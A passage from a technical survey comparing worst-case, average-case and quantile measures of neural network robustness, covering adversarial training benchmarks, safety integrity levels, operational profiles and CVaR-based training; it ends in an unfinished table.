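| Test set and limit | Network | Clean (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Ordinary training | 94.78 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Madry and colleagues (2018) | 87.14 | 44.04 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) | 93.68 | 73.71 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | MeanSparse (2024) | 78.80 | 62.12 |

The CIFAR-10 figures come from RobustBench and the ImageNet figures from Bunzel. The CIFAR-10 record seems to have stood since 2024, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists Bartoldson's network first. An attacker can still make this network mislabel about a fifth of the test images it otherwise gets right.

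Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) reached 71.54% accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack with larger networks and more artificial training images (*Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*). If they used the ImageNet leaderboard's perturbation limit of 4/255, their result is more than nine percentage points above its top entry.

Much of the progress on CIFAR-10 also involved training on artificial images. Bartoldson and colleagues used 300 million, compared with 50,000 images in the original training set. In *Rethinking RobustBench*, Pan, Tang and colleagues investigate whether such images resemble the test images so closely that they inflate the scores. If so, part of the rise in scores since 2018 reflects this resemblance more than robustness.

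### The choice of perturbation set

A worst-case score needs no distribution, but it depends heavily on which changes the test allows. Most results use the $\ell_\infty$ limit, which caps how far any single number may move. Other common limits cap the Euclidean length of the whole change ($\ell_2$) or the sum of all the individual movements ($\ell_1$). The sets of changes these limits allow overlap, but none of the usual ones contains the others. For example, changing one number in a CIFAR-10 image from 0 to 1 gives a sum of 1 but is about 32 times the usual $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255, while moving every number by 8/255 stays within that limit and gives a sum of about 96. Training only against $\ell_\infty$ changes therefore never exposes a network to large changes in a few pixels.

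*Auto-ART* tested ten RobustBench networks under all three kinds of limit. On average, their accuracy was 12.3 points lower across the three kinds than under $\ell_\infty$ alone. Under each network's worst kind, it was 23.5 points lower on average, a drop from the low 60s to about 40%. The $\ell_1$ attacks consistently reduced accuracy the most.

The exact size of the fall is uncertain, because it depends on how large a change each limit allows and because three of the ten networks appear with accuracies that RobustBench lists for different networks. But the 23.5 points come from choosing the worst kind of change once per network, and an attacker who chose it separately for each image would lower accuracy at least as much. *Auto-ART* also cites a benchmark by Dai and colleagues with nine attacks at 20 strengths each, where the worst-case accuracy of 16 networks was below random guessing.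 That result means less if the strongest attacks were very strong, since a large enough change can turn an image of a cat into an image of a dog.

This objection is serious because it turns the security argument against the usual test. An attacker who can search for the worst input can also ignore the 8/255 limit, perhaps by rotating the image or putting a sticker on the object, so a good score on the usual test doesn't show that a system is secure.

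A bad score is still informative. Enlarging the perturbation set cannot raise worst-case accuracy, so 73.71% is an upper bound for Bartoldson's network against any attacker who can make changes of 8/255, whatever else they can do. Evaluators can also test more sets. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training* reports accuracy at four limits from 1/255 to 8/255, which shows how quickly accuracy falls as the limit increases.

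Robustness to one set of changes also carries over to other sets to some extent. Singh, Croce and Hein, in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, found that some network designs are more robust than others to kinds of change not used in training. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024), a very large network trained on web-scale data beat the earlier ImageNet records for $\ell_\infty$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_1$ changes by 11.4, 14.2 and 12.9 points. A network that resists all three therefore seems more attainable, though these results don't cover rotations or stickers.

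Average-case scores don't escape the problem either. Their users must choose which changes can occur and then also how likely each one is.

### Systems that nobody attacks

Most systems probably don't have attackers who compute gradients to fool them. For example, a network that sorts fruit on a conveyor belt has to deal with dust and bad light, and an error that occurs once in 100 million disturbances may never matter. There is little firm evidence on how often attacks happen. *Auto-ART* found no field studies of attacks on working systems among the nine sources it reviewed.

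Attackers can't run PGD directly on a network without its weights, which companies often keep secret, but they have other methods. Square Attack needs only the network's outputs, and attackers can also compute changes on one network and use them on another. RobustBench lists a defence that scored 71.28% under AutoAttack but only 64.20% once evaluators added changes computed on the network from which it had been built. Those two networks were unusually closely related, so changes computed on an unrelated network may work less well.

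Defenders of the worst-case score also argue that it matters even without an attacker. Brau and colleagues use the word "attack" for convenience and note that their treatment doesn't require intent. To them, a worst-case test shows how subtle a disturbance can be and still break the system. It also protects against a wrong guess about the disturbances, such as when a factory replaces a camera and the noise changes in a way nobody measured. The maintainers of RobustBench list further uses of robust networks, including transfer learning (reusing a trained network for a new task) and interpretability. These uses are reasons to train robust networks, but they don't show that worst-case accuracy is the right measure of how reliable a system will be.

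The argument from a wrong guess is the most relevant one for a system without attackers, and its strength depends on how wrong the guess could be. Ten failures among 10,000 changes become dangerous if a new camera produces mostly those ten, but the camera's noise isn't chosen to cause errors, and in 3,072 dimensions it would have to line up closely with the direction of the nearest error. The worst-case score gives that possibility full weight, however unlikely it is, and adversarial training usually reduces clean accuracy somewhat. For the fruit sorter, that could mean more mistakes every day in return for protection against a disturbance that may never occur. The security argument applies in full to a spam filter or a face-recognition lock, because people have a reason to search for their failures.

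## The case for measuring how often a network fails

Engineers whose systems face sensor noise, fog and worn parts, but no attacker, mainly need to know whether failures are rare enough. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, give the example of a network that classifies objects in the path of a self-driving car. Such a network is unlikely to be perfectly robust, and one large enough to be useful is probably too large for a complete proof, but the manufacturer still has to decide whether to deploy it. Webb and colleagues argue that most applications have some acceptable level of risk, so it is enough to show that the probability of failure is below a threshold.

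A worst-case test is a poor guide to that decision, because it doesn't distinguish rare failures from common ones. Webb and colleagues studied 500 properties of a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. A worst-case test counts 172 of them as failures, because at least one input violates each. For eight of these, ten billion random inputs produced no violations, while for others violations were common.

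### Acceptable failure rates

IEC 61508, an international standard for automatic protection systems, starts from the premise that engineers can reduce risk but never bring it to zero. It defines four safety integrity levels, each with a target range. For a protection system that has to act at most once a year, such as an emergency shutdown, the target is the probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that the system doesn't respond when it should. For one that acts more often or continuously, the target is a rate of dangerous failures per hour. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024) lists the first set of targets, and a document from the sensor manufacturer Pepperl+Fuchs covers both kinds. The upper limits are:

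| Level | On demand: less than one failure in | Frequent or continuous use: less than one dangerous failure in |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 demands | 100,000 hours (11 years) |
| 2 | 100 demands | 1 million hours (114 years) |
| 3 | 1,000 demands | 10 million hours (1,140 years) |
| 4 | 10,000 demands | 100 million hours (11,400 years) |

The hourly targets are very strict for a network in constant use. If every error were dangerous, a network that classified ten images a second could misclassify at most about 3 in 10 billion and still meet level 1.

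To check a design against a target, engineers calculate a failure probability for each part and combine the results. In an example from the 61508 Association, a system closes a valve when the pressure gets too high. It has three pressure sensors, two of which must agree, a logic unit, and two valves, either of which is enough. The sensors contribute 0.000236 to the probability of failure on demand, the logic unit 0.0000019 and the valves 0.00105. The total is 0.00129, or one failure in 777 demands, which meets level 2. This figure depends heavily on the assumptions. With yearly inspections that miss some faults, and more cautious assumptions about failures that the sensors share, the calculated rate for the same equipment is one failure in 295 demands.

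These calculations cover hardware that breaks down at random. A trained network doesn't wear out, and it normally gives the same answer for the same image. The randomness comes from the inputs, so the network's failure rate depends on which inputs it receives.

### Operational profiles

Software engineers call the distribution of inputs that a program meets in use its operational profile. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, use it to adapt the probability of failure on demand to classifiers. Their probability of misclassification per input is

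$$\lambda=\int \mathbf{1}[\text{the network misclassifies } x]\;\mathrm{Op}(x)\,dx,$$

where $\mathrm{Op}(x)$ is the probability density of $x$ under the profile and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. In a long run of use, $\lambda$ is the share of inputs that the network gets wrong.

Suppose a network mislabels 1% of clear images and 20% of foggy ones. On a test set with equal numbers of each, its error rate is 10.5%. In a town where 2% of images are foggy, the rate is 1.4%, and on a coast where 30% are foggy, it is 6.7%. Zhao, Huang and colleagues point out in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation and Operational Profiles* (2021) that ordinary test accuracy estimates reliability only if the test set matches the operational profile, meaning the mix of inputs the network meets in use. It often doesn't,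 because people tend to collect balanced data so that the network learns every class.

Dong and colleagues tested a way to combine the profile with robustness measurements, using an artificial problem in which a network labeled points in a square. They divided the square into 62,500 cells, estimated the failure probability in each from random points, and weighted each cell by how often inputs fall there. The average failure probability was 0.30% without the weights and 0.49% with them, because inputs were especially common near the decision boundary, where the network made most of its errors.

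The network's error rate on ordinary test points, however, was 1.80%, more than three times the method's estimate. If those points followed the same profile, both figures estimate the same quantity and should roughly agree. One possible reason for the gap is that the method assumes the network's most frequent answer is correct in cells without data, where the correct label is unknown. A cell in which the network always gives the same wrong answer would then count as having no errors.

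### One input and the whole network

The operational profile describes which inputs arrive, and the perturbation distribution $\mathfrak{r}$ describes how chance disturbs each of them. For an input $x$ with correct label $y$, the failure probability is

$$q(x,y)=\mathbb{P}_{\delta\sim\mathfrak{r}}\big(h(x+\delta)\neq y\big),$$

and the input's local probabilistic robustness (local PR) is $1-q(x,y)$.

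Webb and colleagues defined an early version of this quantity, but they count a failure whenever the disturbance changes the network's label, whether or not the original label was right. Zhao (2025) does the same in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, a survey of the subject. Zhao and colleagues show that under this definition, a useless classifier that labels every input "dogs" is perfectly robust, because its label never changes.

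Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019), in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, compare with the correct label instead and average over the input distribution. They call the result the total statistical robustness metric:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[q(x,y)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim\mathfrak{r}}\,\mathbf{1}[h(x+\delta)\neq y]\Big].$$

Despite the quantity's name, lower values are better, and total PR is one minus this value. The right-hand side is the first section's average-case objective with the 0–1 loss, whose mean for one input is $q$. Anyone who reports accuracy on randomly disturbed images is therefore estimating total PR. With the cross-entropy loss, the same double average is useful for training but is no longer a probability.

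Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, use the term "probabilistic robustness" for a different property. They draw two inputs from the input distribution $D$, consider only pairs at most a distance $d$ apart, and require

$$\mathbb{P}_{x,x'\sim D}\Big(\|f(x')-f(x)\|\le k\,\|x'-x\|\ \Big|\ \|x'-x\|\le d\Big)\ \ge\ 1-\epsilon.$$

Here $f$ gives the network's numerical outputs, such as its class probabilities, and $k$ is a constant that limits how fast they may change. The definition requires nearby inputs to have similar outputs in all but a fraction $\epsilon$ of cases. It doesn't involve correct labels, so a network with a constant output satisfies it. The predicted label can also change without violating the definition, for example when the probability of "cat" drops from 51% to 49%.

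Both inputs in a pair must be ones that occur in use, which suits short lists of sensor readings better than photographs. Two photographs taken separately are hardly ever within 8/255 of each other in every pixel value. Dong and colleagues cite a finding that images with different labels in standard collections differ by at least six times the usual perturbation limit. Local PR avoids this problem by perturbing the first input to create the second.

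### Corruption benchmarks

The most common practical tests of average-case robustness use fixed collections of damaged images. ImageNet-C, Hendrycks and Dietterich's benchmark, contains 75 damaged copies of each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, one for every combination of corruption type and severity. Accuracy over all the copies estimates total PR under a distribution in which the 75 conditions are equally likely. On the ImageNet-C leaderboard that RobustBench maintains, an ordinarily trained ResNet50 labels about 77% of clean images correctly but only about 39% of damaged ones. One of the strongest networks listed, a vision transformer from 2022, reaches about 81% on clean images and 68% on damaged ones.

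Hendrycks and Dietterich's summary score is not a probability, because it divides the errors on each corruption by those of AlexNet, an older network. It also weights all corruptions equally, whereas an operational profile would weight them by how often they occur in use. A camera inside a factory never encounters snow, while a delivery robot in Norway may encounter it for months, so the same score can be too pessimistic for the camera and too optimistic for the robot. The benchmark also has only 75 copies of each image, too few to show that a network fails on a particular image once in 10,000 disturbances.

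### Inputs that fail often

Wang and colleagues argue that a worst-case score can favour the wrong network. They imagine two networks that diagnose disease from medical scans, where the noise varies between hospitals. The first withstands every allowed change on 80% of scans, but random noise often fools it on the rest. The second withstands every allowed change on far fewer scans, but gives the right answer under 95% of random changes overall. The first has the better worst-case score, but if random noise fools it half the time on the remaining 20% of scans, it misdiagnoses 10% of patients, compared with 5% for the second.

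Their CIFAR-10 results show a milder version of this conflict. Under random changes of up to about 8/255, a network trained on noisy images was right 92.4% of the time and an adversarially trained one 88.1%. Under attack, accuracy fell to 0.2% and 40.1%, respectively. If the changes are only random, choosing the network with the better worst-case score means 57% more errors.

The main objection to the average is that it can hide a few inputs that fail often. The second diagnostic network's 5% failure rate could mean that every patient has a 5% chance of a wrong diagnosis, or that 5% of patients get one every time. Scanning each patient again with fresh noise distinguishes the two cases. Both diagnoses are wrong for 0.25% of patients in the first case and for 5% in the second.

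Real networks seem to be closer to the second case. Wang and colleagues report that a small group of fragile inputs typically accounts for most of the average loss. The average therefore takes little compute to estimate, since one noisy copy per image is often enough, but a single copy is too few to identify the fragile images. Reporting local PR for each input would identify them, although very small failure probabilities are hard to measure.

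The other objection is that people seldom know the distribution of disturbances. When Wang and colleagues made the test noise about three times as large, the accuracy of their noise-trained network fell from 92.4% to 76.0%. They recommend training with stronger noise than one expects. A network trained on the larger noise scored 89.9% under it and 88.1% under the smaller noise, about four points below the network trained on the smaller noise. Mangal and colleagues expect the exact distribution to be unknown in most cases, and suggest that a result for some standard distribution is still informative. Neither suggestion helps with disturbances that nobody anticipated. Webb and colleagues accept that, against an effective attacker, the distance to the nearest failure may matter more than how common failures are.

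### From the network to the system

An accurate failure rate for a network does not by itself show whether the system using it is safe. Zhao stresses that safety belongs to the whole system, which may include backups, fail-safes and human supervisors. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which applies systems safety engineering to AI, likewise attributes accidents to the system's structure, including how people operate and manage it. The same error rate can therefore be harmless in one system and deadly in another. Dong and colleagues give the example of traffic lights, where mistaking red for green is a safety problem but mistaking green for red only worsens performance.

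Zhao describes three tasks that remain. The first is to choose a reliability measure for the system and decide how much risk is acceptable. Dong and colleagues note that existing safety standards don't yet fit systems with learned components. They list principles that could fill the gap, such as the French railway rule that a new system must be at least as safe as comparable existing ones. For an underwater vehicle that inspects pipelines and cables, they suggest the record of human divers as a benchmark, but there was little data on how well divers perform.

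The second is to work out how an error by the network becomes a failure of the system. In the underwater vehicle, a misclassified object can lead to erratic navigation and then to a collision. Acoustic guidance could break this chain, as could a rule to keep the maximum safe distance when the network is uncertain. Engineers draw such chains as a fault tree, which combines the probabilities of individual faults into the probability of an accident. They can then work backwards from an acceptable accident rate to the error rate that the network must meet. Tests of the network then have to reflect how the system is used, with realistic noise, and count only the errors that matter to the system as failures.

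Backups help less when they tend to fail together. By the 61508 Association's figures, a single pressure sensor would fail on about 0.22% of demands. Voting among three sensors reduces this to 0.024%, and about 93% of the remaining failure rate comes from assuming that one failure in ten affects all three at once. Three copies of the same network would all fail on the same image, so voting among them wouldn't help. A sonar and a camera are less likely to fail together, but the fault tree must still include an estimate of how often they do.

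The third is to carry the uncertainty in each estimate through to the final claim. Most methods for estimating PR come with a confidence level, but Zhao considers it harder to combine these levels systematically across a whole system. One of the open problems listed in the survey is a complete case study that goes from the noise around single images to a safety claim for a working system.

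## The case for a quantile guarantee

An average failure rate can be low even if the network fails almost every time on a few inputs. Robey and colleagues' method, probabilistically robust learning, avoids this by limiting each input's failure rate. An input passes if the network labels it correctly under all but a fraction $\rho$ of random changes to it. With $\rho=0.01$, a cat photograph passes if the network mislabels at most 1% of its noisy copies.

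A limit of this kind distinguishes between the two ways the diagnostic network in the previous section could fail 5% of the time. At $\rho=0.01$, no patient passes if the errors are spread evenly across patients, and 95% pass if the same 5% of patients are misdiagnosed every time.

The tolerance $\rho$ is also easy to interpret. A manufacturer that accepts one failure in a thousand can write $\rho=0.001$ into a specification.

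### From every change to most changes

The derivation starts from the worst-case loss. The maximum of $L(\delta)$ is the smallest number that no loss in the perturbation set exceeds:

$$\max_{\delta\in\Delta}L(\delta)=\min\{t:\ L(\delta)\le t\ \text{ for every }\delta\in\Delta\}.$$

Robey and colleagues replace "for every change" with "with probability at least $1-\rho$":

$$Q_\rho=\min\{u:\ \mathbb{P}_{\delta\sim\mathfrak{r}}\big(L(\delta)\le u\big)\ge 1-\rho\}.$$

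The quantile loss is the smallest value that the loss exceeds on at most a share $\rho$ of random changes. Robey and colleagues call it the $\rho$-essential supremum, and it is known in finance as value at risk. At $\rho=0$ it is the maximum loss, ignoring changes with zero probability, and at $\rho=0.5$ it is the median loss. Training minimizes the average quantile loss over all inputs.

With the 0–1 loss, $Q_\rho$ is 0 if the input's failure probability $q(x,y)$ is at most $\rho$, and 1 otherwise. The share of inputs that pass is the quantile accuracy:

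$$\mathrm{ProbAcc}(\rho)=\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)}\big(q(x,y)\le\rho\big).$$

Quantile accuracy also limits the average failure rate. If 90% of inputs pass at $\rho=0.01$, those inputs fail on at most 1% of their changes. Even if the other 10% fail on every change, the average failure rate is at most 10.9%.

Relaxing a strict requirement in this way is an old idea. In 1958 Charnes, Cooper and Symonds studied how to plan production of heating oil, whose demand depends on the weather. Covering every possible winter would take very large stocks, so a planner can instead require that stocks suffice with a chosen probability. Operations researchers call this a chance constraint, and control engineers use it too. A related idea in computer science, smoothed analysis, helps explain why a standard optimization algorithm is usually fast even though a few contrived problems make it extremely slow.

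The argument in all these fields is that a few rare events account for most of the sacrifice needed to prepare for the worst. Robey and colleagues make the same argument for neural networks. They prove that, in some simple models, allowing failure on even a tiny fraction of perturbations avoids most of the loss in clean accuracy and most of the extra training data that worst-case robustness requires.

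### Scoring the toy case

In the toy case from the first section, 9,900 changes have a loss of 0.1, 90 have a loss of 1, and ten have a loss of 8 and cause errors. At $\rho=0.01$ the criterion allows 100 exceptions. Exactly 100 changes have a loss above 0.1, so the quantile loss is 0.1. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the mean loss over the worst share $\rho$ of changes, which here is $(90\times1+10\times8)/100=1.7$.

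| Criterion | $\rho=0.01$ (worst 100 changes) | $\rho=0.001$ (worst 10 changes) |
|---|---|---|
| Quantile loss | 0.1 | 1 |
| CVaR | 1.7 | 8 |

The failure probability is 0.001, so the input passes the 0–1 version of the test at both tolerances.

The better repair depends on whether the engineer uses the quantile loss or CVaR. One repair fixed the ten errors, and the other cut the loss on the 9,900 easy changes to zero but left the errors in place. At $\rho=0.01$, fixing the errors lowers CVaR from 1.7 to 0.91 but leaves the quantile loss at 0.1. Improving the easy changes lowers the quantile loss to 0 but leaves CVaR at 1.7.

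This result follows from the definition of the quantile loss, since ten errors in 10,000 are within a tolerance of 1%. But the quantile loss doesn't measure how bad those errors are. If the loss on those ten changes rose from 8 to 8,000, the quantile loss would stay the same at both tolerances.

### Why training uses CVaR instead

It is difficult to train a network to lower the quantile loss directly, because gradient methods need a score that responds to small improvements, and the quantile loss depends only on the changes right at the cutoff. A small change in $\rho$ can also make the quantile loss jump. In the toy case, lowering $\rho$ from 0.01 to 0.0099 raises the quantile loss from 0.1 to 1, but raises CVaR only from 1.70 to 1.71.

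The quantile loss also isn't convex. If a score is convex, averaging two patterns of losses never gives a score higher than the average of their two scores. Suppose that one network has a loss of 8 on 0.8% of the changes, a second has the same loss on a different 0.8%, and both have zero loss elsewhere. At $\rho=0.01$, each network's quantile loss is 0. Averaging their losses change by change gives a loss of 4 on 1.6% of the changes, so the quantile loss of the average is 4. CVaR, which is convex, is 6.4 for each network and 4 for the average.

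CVaR can't be lower than the quantile loss, because it averages losses that are all at least that high. It also follows from the quantile constraint by a single replacement. The constraint counts each change with a loss above $u$ as 1 and every other change as 0, and requires the average count to be at most $\rho$. To remove the sudden step from 0 to 1, one can use a ramp that is zero up to a threshold $\alpha$ and then rises in a straight line, reaching 1 at $u$. The ramp is never below the step:

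$$\mathbf{1}[L>u]\ \le\ \frac{[L-\alpha]_+}{u-\alpha},$$

where $[z]_+$ is $z$ if $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise. If the average of the ramp is at most $\rho$, then $u$ is at least $\alpha+\mathbb{E}[L-\alpha]_+/\rho$. Choosing the threshold that makes this bound as small as possible gives CVaR:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}\ (\text{worst share }\rho)=\min_{\alpha}\Big\{\alpha+\frac{1}{\rho}\,\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim\mathfrak{r}}\big[L(\delta)-\alpha\big]_+\Big\}.$$

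Any other convex curve that stays above the step and can satisfy the constraint lies on or above one of these ramps, so no convex replacement gives a tighter bound. Robey and colleagues cite Nemirovski and Shapiro (2007) for the general result that CVaR is the tightest convex upper bound on the quantile loss.

In the toy case at $\rho=0.01$, a threshold of 0.1 gives $0.1+(90\times0.9+10\times7.9)/100=1.7$. A threshold of 0 gives 11.6 and a threshold of 2 gives 2.6. The best threshold is the quantile loss, although here any value from 0.1 to 1 does equally well.

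Robey and colleagues write the mean over the worst share $\rho$ of changes with the subscript $1-\rho$, so their $\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.95}$ is the mean over the worst 5%.

### Protection against a wrong guess

CVaR also offers some protection if the perturbation distribution is wrong. *Adaptive Sampling for Stochastic Risk-Averse Learning* (Curi, Levy and colleagues, 2019) uses the fact that CVaR over the worst share $\rho$ equals the highest mean loss under any distribution that makes no change more than $1/\rho$ times as likely as $\mathfrak{r}$ does. The worst-case loss is the same quantity with no limit on that factor. At $\rho=0.01$ the factor is 100, so in the toy case the mean loss can't exceed 1.7 unless some change becomes more than 100 times as likely as before.

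For images, a factor of 100 allows only a small shift in the noise distribution. Suppose a new camera adds Gaussian noise 5% stronger than the old camera's. In 3,072 dimensions, a typical change from the new camera is about 1,900 times as likely as it was with the old one, because small differences in every dimension multiply. The formal bound then no longer applies, even though the stronger noise may barely affect the network.

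### The training loop

Robey and colleagues train the network with the CVaR formula. For each small batch of training images, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Give each image its own threshold $\alpha$.
2. Draw $M$ random changes to each image and compute the loss on each changed copy.
3. Count the copies with a loss at or above the threshold. If they make up more than a share $\rho$ of the copies, raise the threshold, and if they make up less, lower it.
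4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a set number of times, so that the threshold approaches the quantile loss.
5. Adjust the network's weights to reduce the loss on the copies above the threshold, and ignore the rest.

Step 3 solves a convex problem for any network, so the threshold can't get stuck at a local optimum as PGD can. However, random draws rarely include the changes that matter. Robey and colleagues used 20 draws per image because more draws made the networks more robust. At $\rho=0.01$, there is an 82% chance that none of the 20 comes from the worst 1% of changes. The threshold also moves in coarse steps. It falls by one unit if no copy is above it and rises by four if one copy is, so every update moves it.

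These problems may explain why larger training values of $\rho$ tended to give better quantile accuracy, even at strict tolerances, when Robey and colleagues chose among eight values from 0.01 to 4. They suggest that training is unstable when $\rho$ is small. But $\rho$ as a share can't exceed 1, and at $\rho=1$ the worst share includes every change, so CVaR is the mean. The training value is therefore a setting to tune and need not match the test tolerance. If the best networks used values near 1, much of their advantage may come from averaging over 20 noisy copies of each image, and little from concentrating on the worst ones.

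Robey and colleagues also say their method takes considerably less computation than adversarial training, which is hard to reconcile with these settings. With twenty draws and ten threshold steps, each update takes 200 forward passes per image, whereas training with ten-step PGD takes 11 forward and 11 backward passes. Their method may still take less time on suitable hardware, because the random draws can run in parallel while PGD steps must run one after another.

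### Results on CIFAR-10

Robey and colleagues compared their method with nine others, using uniform noise of up to 8/255. The table shows five of the resulting networks, with accuracies in percent:

| Training | Clean | Random changes | Under attack (PGD) | ProbAcc(0.1) | ProbAcc(0.05) | ProbAcc(0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.38 | 91.31 | 1.25 | 86.35 | 84.20 | 79.17 |
| Noise | 94.21 | 91.15 | 1.08 | 86.35 | 84.15 | 79.19 |
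| Adversarial (PGD) | 84.38 | 84.15 | 47.07 | 83.18 | 82.90 | 82.32 |
| Adversarial (DALE) | 84.83 | 84.69 | 50.02 | 83.77 | 83.53 | 82.90 |
| CVaR | 93.82 | 93.77 | 0.71 | 91.45 | 90.63 | 88.55 |

CVaR training has the highest quantile accuracy at all three tolerances and lowers clean accuracy by only about half a point. At $\rho=0.01$ it beats PGD training by 6.23 points and DALE, another form of adversarial training, by 5.65.

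PGD training scores lower mainly because its network makes more mistakes on clean images. Its accuracy falls by 2.06 points between the clean test and the strictest quantile test, compared with 5.27 points for CVaR training and 15.21 for ordinary training. Tightening the tolerance from $\rho=0.05$ to $0.01$ lowers PGD training's accuracy by 0.58 points and CVaR training's by 2.08. If every further fivefold cut in $\rho$ lowered each method's accuracy by the same amount again, PGD training would overtake CVaR training at a tolerance of about one failure in 80,000. This is a rough extrapolation from two tolerances, but it suggests that the choice between the two methods depends on how rare failures have to be.

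Surprisingly, a network trained on the same kind of noise as in the test scores almost exactly the same as one that never saw noise. If better tuning would have raised the noise-trained network's score, the advantage of CVaR training would shrink. That advantage was already smaller on the other two data sets. At $\rho=0.01$, CVaR training led the best alternative by 1.8 points on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, and by 0.2 points on MNIST. In *PRBench*, a larger and later benchmark, Zhang and colleagues found that adversarial training usually does better on random failures too.

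The quantile accuracies are estimates from a limited number of random changes. With 100 draws per image, an image passes at $\rho=0.01$ if at most one draw causes an error. An image with a true failure probability of 2% would still pass about 40% of the time.

### Almost no protection against an attacker

CVaR training leaves the network with 0.71% accuracy under attack, slightly lower than with ordinary training. So at least 87.8% of the test images pass the quantile test at $\rho=0.01$ and still fail under an attack of the same maximum size. This is consistent with the definition, because the criterion allows the network to fail on 1% of the changes, and an attacker can choose from that 1%.

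A tolerance of 1% requires little, as the earlier example of a flat boundary under uniform noise shows. An image passes at $\rho=0.01$ if the boundary is at least 0.042 away, but an attacker can move the image about 33 times that distance. To cross a boundary at 0.042, the attacker needs to change each number in the image by only about a quarter of one step on the 0-to-255 scale.

Tightening the tolerance helps very little, since even a tolerance of two failures in 100 million only requires the boundary to be 0.1 away. Robey and colleagues report that training with smaller values of $\rho$ raised accuracy under attack but lowered clean accuracy. On MNIST, their method reached 26.03% accuracy under attack, compared with 5.23% for noise training and 94.45% for PGD training. Zhao likewise concludes that training on quantile-type losses improves adversarial robustness very little.

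The quantile criterion is meant to limit failures under random disturbances, so the 0.71% figure doesn't refute it. The figure does count against describing the trained network as halfway between average-case and worst-case robustness. That network scores better than the ordinary one under random changes, but neither withstands attack.

### Entropic value at risk

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, in *PRASS* (2024), object that CVaR uses only the tail of the losses and ignores the rest. They train with entropic value at risk (EVaR), which Ahmadi-Javid introduced in 2012. For the worst share $\rho$, it is

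$$\mathrm{EVaR}=\inf_{\zeta>0}\ \frac{1}{\zeta}\ln\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim\mathfrak{r}}\big[e^{\zeta L(\delta)}\big]}{\rho}.$$

The exponential gives large losses much more weight than small ones, but every loss contributes. EVaR is never lower than CVaR, which is never lower than the quantile loss. In the toy case at $\rho=0.01$, the three are about 6.0, 1.7 and 0.1, so EVaR is much closer to the maximum of 8 than the other two are.

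PRASS also adjusts the noise during training. It searches among Gaussian distributions for one that raises EVaR, then trains the network on that distribution. On CIFAR-10, the resulting network had 91.99% clean accuracy, 87.01% quantile accuracy at $\rho=0.01$ and 5.09% accuracy under attack. PGD training reached 80.31%, 78.32% and 44.49% on the same measures in the same experiments. PRASS shows the same pattern as CVaR training, with high quantile accuracy and very little resistance to attack.

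### Percentiles over changes, inputs and environments

A claim that a network is "99% robust" can refer to three different percentiles, depending on what varies:

| What varies | What is measured | What a 99% guarantee leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Random changes to one input | Loss after each change | The worst 1% of changes to that input |
| Inputs | Smallest change that causes an error | The most fragile 1% of inputs |
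| Environments | Average loss in each environment | The worst 1% of environments |

A company that installs cameras in 100 factories could see different failures depending on what the percentile is taken over. A percentile over changes allows any image to fail occasionally. A percentile over inputs allows a few kinds of image to fail whenever someone attacks them. A percentile over environments allows one factory to receive a system that works badly all the time.

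Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, study the percentile over inputs. For each image, they look for the critical epsilon, the largest limit within which no change can make the network misclassify the image. They set a limit and use a verifier to check whether any change within it causes a misclassification. They lower the limit if one does and raise it if none does, narrowing the range each time. Running two of these checks in parallel, they needed almost two hours per image on average, even for small networks that classify MNIST digits.

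The result is a distribution of critical values over the images, which Bosman and colleagues call a robustness distribution. It gives the certified accuracy at every limit, counting only images that the network labels correctly when they are unchanged. Comparing networks at a single limit can be misleading. At 0.012, a limit many studies use, one network withstood every change on 100% of the training images tested and another on 93%. At 0.04 the order reversed, with 49% for the first network and 66% for the second.

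For 11 of 12 ordinarily trained MNIST networks, the critical values were consistent with a log-normal distribution, meaning their logarithms follow a normal curve. If the shape is known, a moderate number of images is enough to estimate how fragile the rest are. For the network with 93% and 66%, a log-normal curve through those two points puts the median at about 0.06 and the most fragile 1% of images below 0.005. The 1% estimate is weakly supported, because Bosman and colleagues used at most 100 training images per network, and a test on so few could easily miss a departure from the log-normal shape.

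The log-normal shape also failed to hold for most of the adversarially trained networks. On some of the CIFAR-10 and traffic-sign networks, the verifier ran out of time or memory too often to give dependable distributions. An image's fragility on one network is also a poor guide to its fragility on another. Between pairs of the 12 MNIST networks, the average rank correlation of the critical values on test images was only 0.39.

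Environments add a different kind of variation, because all the images from one place share the same conditions. Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, apply the quantile idea to this case. They treat environments, such as hospitals or camera locations, as random draws from a larger population. Let $R_e$ be the network's average loss in environment $e$. Training then minimizes the level that $R_e$ stays below with probability at least $1-\rho$:

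$$\min_{\theta,\,t}\ t\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{P}_e\big(R_e(\theta)\le t\big)\ge 1-\rho.$$

Researchers can generate as much noise as they like, but they usually have data from only a few environments. Eastwood and colleagues therefore fit a smooth curve to the average loss in each training environment. The curve extends beyond the largest loss observed, which allows for new environments that are worse than any in training. How much worse depends on the smoothing method, so an estimate of a strict percentile from ten hospitals is partly an assumption.

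They tested the method on iWildCam, a collection of animal photographs from automatic cameras, with 243 cameras for training and 48 others for testing:

| Training | Mean loss | 90th percentile of cameras | Worst camera |
|---|---|---|---|
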